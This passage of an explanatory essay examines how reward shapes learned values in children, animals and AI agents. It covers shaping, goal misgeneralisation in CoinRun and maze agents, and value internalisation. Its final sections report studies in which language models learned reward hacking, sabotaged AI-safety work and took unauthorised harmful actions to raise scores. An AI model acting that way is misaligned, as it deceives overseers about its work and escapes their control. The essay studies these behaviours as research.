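If each child averages her rewards, the first learns a value of 0.7 for cousins and 0.3 for strangers, while the second learns 0.8 for sharing and 0.2 for keeping. When they meet a new child at the park, the first would rather find her cousin, while the second gets out her toys to share. Their rewards were identical, so their values must differ because one grouped the afternoons by playmate and the other by whether she shared.

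Someone who traces values to reward could reply that the girls will eventually learn better ways to divide situations into states. The reward depends on both who is there and whether they share, so a child who noticed both could predict it more accurately. Sotala's Atari program came to group situations in a way that reflected their value. If reward shapes the states as well as the values, the states contribute nothing independent of reward.

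Aronowitz accepts that an idealised agent could work out its states from its rewards in this way, but argues that humans don't do this and wouldn't do best if they did. This may be partly because a child has to divide up the world before she has had many rewards, and how she divides it affects what she tries next. The first girl may rarely play with strangers, and so never find out how much she would enjoy sharing with them. People also take many of their categories from the language and customs around them.

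Byrnes's account is compatible with the same point. The cake-eater formed his concepts of cake and of himself by predicting what he would sense, before the reward arrived. If concepts form that way, two people with the same innate drives but different languages or surroundings might attach the same rewards to different things.

### Plans, instructions and imitation

A 2024 review by a writer with a degree in cognitive science compared shard theory with psychological research on learning and attention. It concluded that the theory captures conditioning fairly well but does not adequately cover the top-down influence of a person's goals and beliefs on what they notice and do.

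Rewards can influence attention from the bottom up. In a 2016 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later caught their attention automatically, and did so more in people whose brains released more dopamine. Influence can also be top-down, as when someone wants a carton of juice in the office fridge but leaves it alone after remembering that it belongs to a colleague.

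Shard theory allows for self-restraint. Pope and Turner say that a shard concerned with health could make someone avoid the sweets aisle, so that the shard for sweets never becomes active. The important question is where the restraining goal came from. The review argues that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from watching and listening to others, not from their own rewards. It offers no test of this claim, but it does identify a gap, since Pope and Turner say that their original account leaves out imitation, culture and moral reflection.

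Experimental evidence suggests that words alone can turn something into a reward, at least for a while. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues asked people to learn by trial and error which choices led to a particular picture. The pictures were new to them and had never been paired with money or any other reward, but the instructions made one of them the goal. People learned from seeing the goal picture much as they learned from winning points, and seeing it produced reward-like activity in brain circuits that use dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for deliberate control, may have helped shape that response.

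Saltzman's rats chose the way to a box only after finding food in it, whereas these people only needed to be told what counted as success. An outcome can therefore come to guide human learning without being paired with a reward. Primary rewards may still have played a part, because the participants may have wanted to do well or to please the researchers, and could have learned to want both through earlier rewards. The experiment also doesn't show that the pictures became lasting values, since a person who works hard to make a picture appear may have no interest in it an hour later.

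Rigoli proposes another route, which he calls imitative incentive learning, in which people come to treat something as an end in itself because others do. A boy whose older cousin collects records might start to want records himself, although nobody has rewarded him for owning any. This could explain how values spread through a community faster than each member could learn them by trial and error.

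The boy's behaviour has other explanations, though. He may enjoy his cousin's company, hope for his approval, or reason that anything his cousin likes so much must be good. In the first two cases, the records get their value from an ordinary social reward. Researchers could test these explanations by having people watch a stranger choose between unfamiliar objects, then choose for themselves without the stranger ever finding out. A preference for the stranger's choice would make approval an unlikely explanation. If that preference lasted after people learned that the object was no better than the others, reasoning from the stranger's example would be a less likely explanation too.

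### Does the list have to include approval?

Much of what people value seems to depend on other people, so an account that traces values to a small set of primary rewards needs to explain why approval is rewarding. If approval isn't a primary reward, children must learn to like it because the adults who smile at them also feed and warm them.

One reason for doubt is that adults who have fed themselves for decades still care what others think of them, even though secondary reinforcers fade when the reward stops following them. But approval continues to bring jobs, invitations and help, so a purely learned liking for it might never have the chance to fade.

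Byrnes has a different reason for treating social drives as innate. He says high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, themselves and language, but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If learning from rewards like food and warmth were enough to produce guilt and sympathy, people who learn well and had ordinary childhoods should acquire both. This favours at least one separate social drive, although Byrnes relies partly on having known a couple of such people, whose childhoods may have differed in ways he couldn't see.

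The account probably needs some primary social reward, then, but it needn't be approval as adults understand it. An inborn circuit could respond to a smile, a warm voice, touch or eye contact, and learning could extend the effect to exam results and prizes. Pope and Turner suggest a crude smile detector of this kind, but admit they can't explain cases such as feeling embarrassed when remembering a drunken text message, since no inborn circuit can recognise a text message and there may be no disapproving face in sight.

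A theory can't be proven wrong if its proponents can add a primary reward for every value it doesn't explain. They could fill gaps of this sort with innate drives for jealousy, status, awe and respect for tradition. Even the sunflower example no longer rules anything out if someone can propose an inborn timidity around tall plants.

It is reasonable to add a reward to the list if there is evidence for it apart from the value it is supposed to explain. Sweetness and curiosity have such evidence, and the experiment with infants and faces slightly supports adding eye contact. A drive for status or fairness would need similar evidence, such as signs that it appears early in children with very different upbringings, or a brain circuit that responds before the child has had time to learn.

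Genetic differences could provide a stricter test. If a value grows out of a particular primary reward, people born with a stronger response to that reward should tend to develop the value more strongly, but only if their experience has connected the two. A child born with an unusually strong response to sweetness should become especially fond of the local sweet shop if she has eaten sweets from it, but no fonder than other children if she has only walked past. Similarly, if children with a strong inborn response to smiles tried no harder than others to please a teacher who often smiled at them, that would count against the idea that their wish to please the teacher comes from smiles.

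## What do artificial agents come to value when trained on reward?

Artificial agents are useful for studying how reward produces learned value because researchers choose the rewards, can record each one, and can look inside the agent after training. By contrast, nobody can list every reward that made a particular child fond of her teacher. However, artificial agents differ from animals in ways that limit the comparison.

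### The bicycle that rode in circles

Some designers add rewards by hand for events that lead to reward, rather than wait for the agent to discover which events those are. In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with a program that rode a simulated bicycle.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a program that first learned to balance a bicycle, with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. At each moment, the program received data on the bicycle's lean and handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how to shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

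Riding to a particular place was harder, because a program that steers at random rarely arrives and so rarely gets the reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used shaping, a method from behavioural psychology that rewards steps towards the desired behaviour. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and wasn't punished on the rest.

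The designers meant the bonus to work like a secondary reinforcer, but they had in effect given the program a second primary reward. A secondary reinforcer loses value when the primary reward stops following it, as the sweet shop's sign did on walks that ended without sweets. The bicycle's bonus was part of the reward function, so it stayed the same on every lap, even if no lap ever reached the goal.

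### A bonus that can't be farmed

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add such bonuses safely. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For each move from s to s′, the agent gets this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves to a worse one. Suppose a cyclist can ride a loop through three spots, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and γ is 1.

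| Move | One-sided bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 |

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a similar example in which each move gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 100. A lap with the one-sided bonus then yields 6 − 3 = 3, so 34 laps yield more than the goal. With the potential-based bonus, a lap yields −3, the same as with no bonus.

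The bonuses also cancel on routes that aren't loops. If we add up the discounted bonuses over n moves, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves:

γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the final state has a potential of 0, every route from the same start collects the same total bonus, −Φ(start), so the bonus can't change which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the same behaviours are always best with and without the bonus.

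The formula matches the temporal-difference error without its reward term, except that potentials replace learned values. If a designer could set each potential to the state's true value, the bonus would give the agent immediate feedback on its mistakes. In the juice example, the bonus for walking from the hallway to the kitchen would be 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the bonus for walking back would be about −0.17. In practice the designer has to guess the values, but even a bad guess doesn't change which behaviour is best.

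Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this bonus learns in the same way as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A safe bonus therefore amounts to a first guess about value that experience can correct, unlike the circling bicycle's bonus, which was a lasting reward. The same distinction separates a learned signal that remains an estimate from one that has become part of the reward function.

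### Agents that ran past the coin

The bicycle agent went wrong because its designers rewarded the wrong behavior. An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly what its designers intended.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

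Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

Some agents still collected the moved coin quite often, probably because it was in their way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it were invisible, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

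More varied training largely fixed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to go after coins anywhere. This fits Rescorla's work on contingency, since an agent can't learn that the coin matters unless the coin sometimes appears without the wall.

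When two features always occur together in training, the learner's biases determine which one it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour more than by shape. Either choice was consistent with its training. To teach it to seek lines, a person would have had to include lines of other colours in training.

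In another of their experiments, an agent behaved like Mill's miser. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

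The keys had been a means to reward, and the agent kept collecting them when they no longer helped. But unlike a miser, who has years to find out that hoarding is pointless, the agent did no learning during the test, so it had no chance to find out that the extra keys were worthless.

### One agent, three answers

The CoinRun agents had a critic to estimate value and an actor to choose actions, like the model of the dogs that kept jumping to avoid shock. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately.

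The critic gave much higher values to situations at the end of a level than to earlier ones, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. An agent seeking the situations its critic rated highest should have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through.

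| Where one looks | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The reward function | Getting the coin |
| The critic's estimates | Being next to the end wall |
| The actor's behaviour | Moving right |

A policy, which is an agent's set of tendencies to act, needn't match any estimate of value. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which actions become more likely. After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic's estimates.

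Some methods don't use a critic. One common way to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, compares the scores of several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reward shapes the model's tendencies, but the method doesn't require the model to store how much reward to expect.

### What researchers found inside a maze network

Looking inside an agent can help when its behaviour has several possible explanations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

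When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

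The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for path length. Cheese just behind a wall could therefore attract the agent more than the length of the path would justify, like the food behind a wall in the earlier example. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued, which is similar to what shard theory claims about people.

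They then looked inside the network for numbers that tracked the position of the cheese. About halfway through its processing, the network holds 128 small grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, high values appeared at the position of the cheese.

To test whether the 11 channels that track the cheese also affect what the agent does, the researchers replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it had been in the same place. The channels evidently influenced the agent's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carried other information.

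Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by raising one number out of 32,768. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the spot in the maze that matched the edited number, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

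Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the activity pattern that the cheese produced made the agent less likely to seek cheese, but adding more of that pattern did not make it more likely. Similarly, the researchers could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but reversing the edit did not weaken it. If a single setting in the network controlled how strongly the agent sought cheese, one would expect changes in both directions to work.

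This is much better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because it identifies part of the process that steers the agent. But those channels may represent only the cheese's location. They don't show how much the agent values cheese, or whether it represents that value at all.

### Pursuing something and valuing it

"Pursuing a correlate of reward" describes an agent's behaviour. The agent reliably reaches something that used to accompany reward, and gets around obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for whether the agent's path is better explained by a goal it was trying to reach or by fixed reactions without a goal.

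In a small grid world, one agent went reliably to the goal's old location, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, and the test gave it a probability of about 0.07. The test separates competent pursuit from a brittle habit, but it would give the same result whether the agent treated the old location as good or had only learned how to reach it.

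Saying that the agent values something is a stronger claim. In animals, the best evidence for a learned reward is that it can teach a new action. Researchers could test a CoinRun agent in a similar way by removing the coins, putting a locked gate in front of the end of the level, and letting the agent continue learning. If the agent valued reaching the end, it might learn to open the gate.

A standard actor–critic agent might well pass this test for a while. Its critic assigns a high value to the end of the level, so opening the gate would produce a positive prediction error. But without a coin there, the critic would gradually lower that value, and the agent would lose its reason to open the gate. In that case, the end of the level would have had value as a predictor of reward, but the agent wouldn't have valued it for its own sake.

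Randløv makes a similar point about an agent that controls a factory machine. The temperature matters to the agent only because the agent has learned that very high temperatures bring a penalty.

### An agent that supplies its own approval

Children often keep behaving as their parents taught them even when no parent is there to approve. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built an agent that does something similar.

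The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward brought a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, since moving still brought a penalty and no longer earned any reward.

The new agent had a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. Once the caregiver had gone, the predictions took the place of the rewards:

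total reward = cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, and the cost is negative. With enough training, this agent reached the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent could also keep learning on its own. After training with one obstacle, it practised with five, guided only by the rewards it predicted. It did better than an agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and its performance did not differ significantly from that of an agent that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that predicting a reward can be easier than planning, because the agent only has to judge the present step, not work out a whole route.

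In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different player reached its goal. A boulder blocked that player's way, and the agent had to move it. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left, but an agent without the second network stopped.

The method failed when the second network was trained on too little data. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave it a twelfth of the usual amount, the agent's predicted rewards rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops for which it wrongly predicted high rewards. The bicycle had also learned to move in a rewarding loop, but this time the error was in what the agent had learned about its caregiver's approval.

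The learned approval lasts because the researchers made the second network learn only while the caregiver is present, so it never learns from the missing rewards. If it treated the caregiver's absence as a long series of zero rewards, its predictions would fade, as learned rewards do in extinction. The model is therefore a working example of a learned signal that has entered the reward function, which is what Rigoli proposes for animals and people. It doesn't show that children's brains work this way.

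Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver who praised the agent for moving the boulder, rather than for the other player's success, would teach it that moving boulders is the goal. A human child would usually understand why she was being praised, but that takes some knowledge of what the adult wants, which this agent doesn't have.

### When language models learn to cheat

Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and then usually train it further with rewards. Often people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this second model to their agent's internal approval. But the second model is normally a separate program used only in training. It shapes the language model's tendencies, but users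 then talk to the language model without any internal approval running alongside it.

Like the bicycle, a language model can earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that learns to write software might produce a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. An important question is whether the model learns only to cheat on such tests or learns something more general.

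Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. In this study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then rewarded it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways the researchers hadn't rewarded, in tests that had little to do with those tasks. For example, it became more willing to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and it sometimes sabotaged work on AI safety.

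Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable helped more. It still learned to cheat, but much less of the bad behaviour spread to other situations.

Reward alone can't easily explain that result, because the model was rewarded for the same kind of behaviour in both cases. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned from text what cheating usually says about someone. Rewarding it for cheating against its instructions may therefore strengthen a general tendency to act like a dishonest person, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following the rules of the task. Alternatively, the unusual instructions may have acted as a context, like the clinic where a boy stops being afraid of dogs, so that the model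 linked what it learned to those instructions and did not apply it without them.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 study, found a narrower pattern in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on 80 tasks that the researchers knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model took harmful and unauthorised actions to get a high score. But it behaved well in tests where nothing was clearly grading it, and it showed no sign of the more general bad character that such training can produce.

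The researchers describe the model as seeking reward on its current task. This is a problem for a simple version of Pope and Turner's argument, in which a baby who drinks juice learns to pursue juice and not reward. A baby doesn't know that rewards exist, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, scores and how companies train such models. If the model is reasoning about its score when it receives reward, then by Pope and Turner's own logic the reward could strengthen a tendency to pursue the score.

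It is still uncertain exactly what this model pursues, because in training a high reward, a satisfied grader and a passed test nearly always occurred together, just as the coin and the wall did. Telling them apart would require tasks in which, for instance, the model could satisfy the grader only by accepting a lower reward. The result also doesn't show how common this kind of reward-seeking is in models that people use, because the researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating in order to produce such a model.

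### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A rat has to learn from experience what a lever does, but a language model already has ideas of money, kindness and cheating before its first reward, because it has learned to predict text about them. It can write like a miser even if it has never been rewarded for gaining money. Later rewards may therefore bring out patterns it learned from text more than they create new values.

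A language model learns by prediction first and gets almost all of its reward later. In Byrnes's account, the brain also forms many of its ideas without reward, by predicting what it will sense. But a child feels hunger, comfort and pain from birth, so her ideas and preferences develop together.

Animals also keep learning during a test, while most of the artificial agents above did not. A rat that presses a lever without getting food will eventually stop. The CoinRun agent would keep running past the coin unless someone retrained it. Its persistence isn't evidence of a strong attachment to the end of the level, because it couldn't lose the habit without further learning.

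Most artificial agents also lack changing bodily needs, so researchers can't make a reward worthless by letting them have their fill of it. They could instead train a language model to earn points for a particular style of answer, tell it that the style no longer earns any, and see whether it drops the style at once. If it did, it was probably using the style to earn points. If it understood the change but kept the style anyway, the cause could be a habit or a learned liking. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether the model would give up points on another task to use the style.
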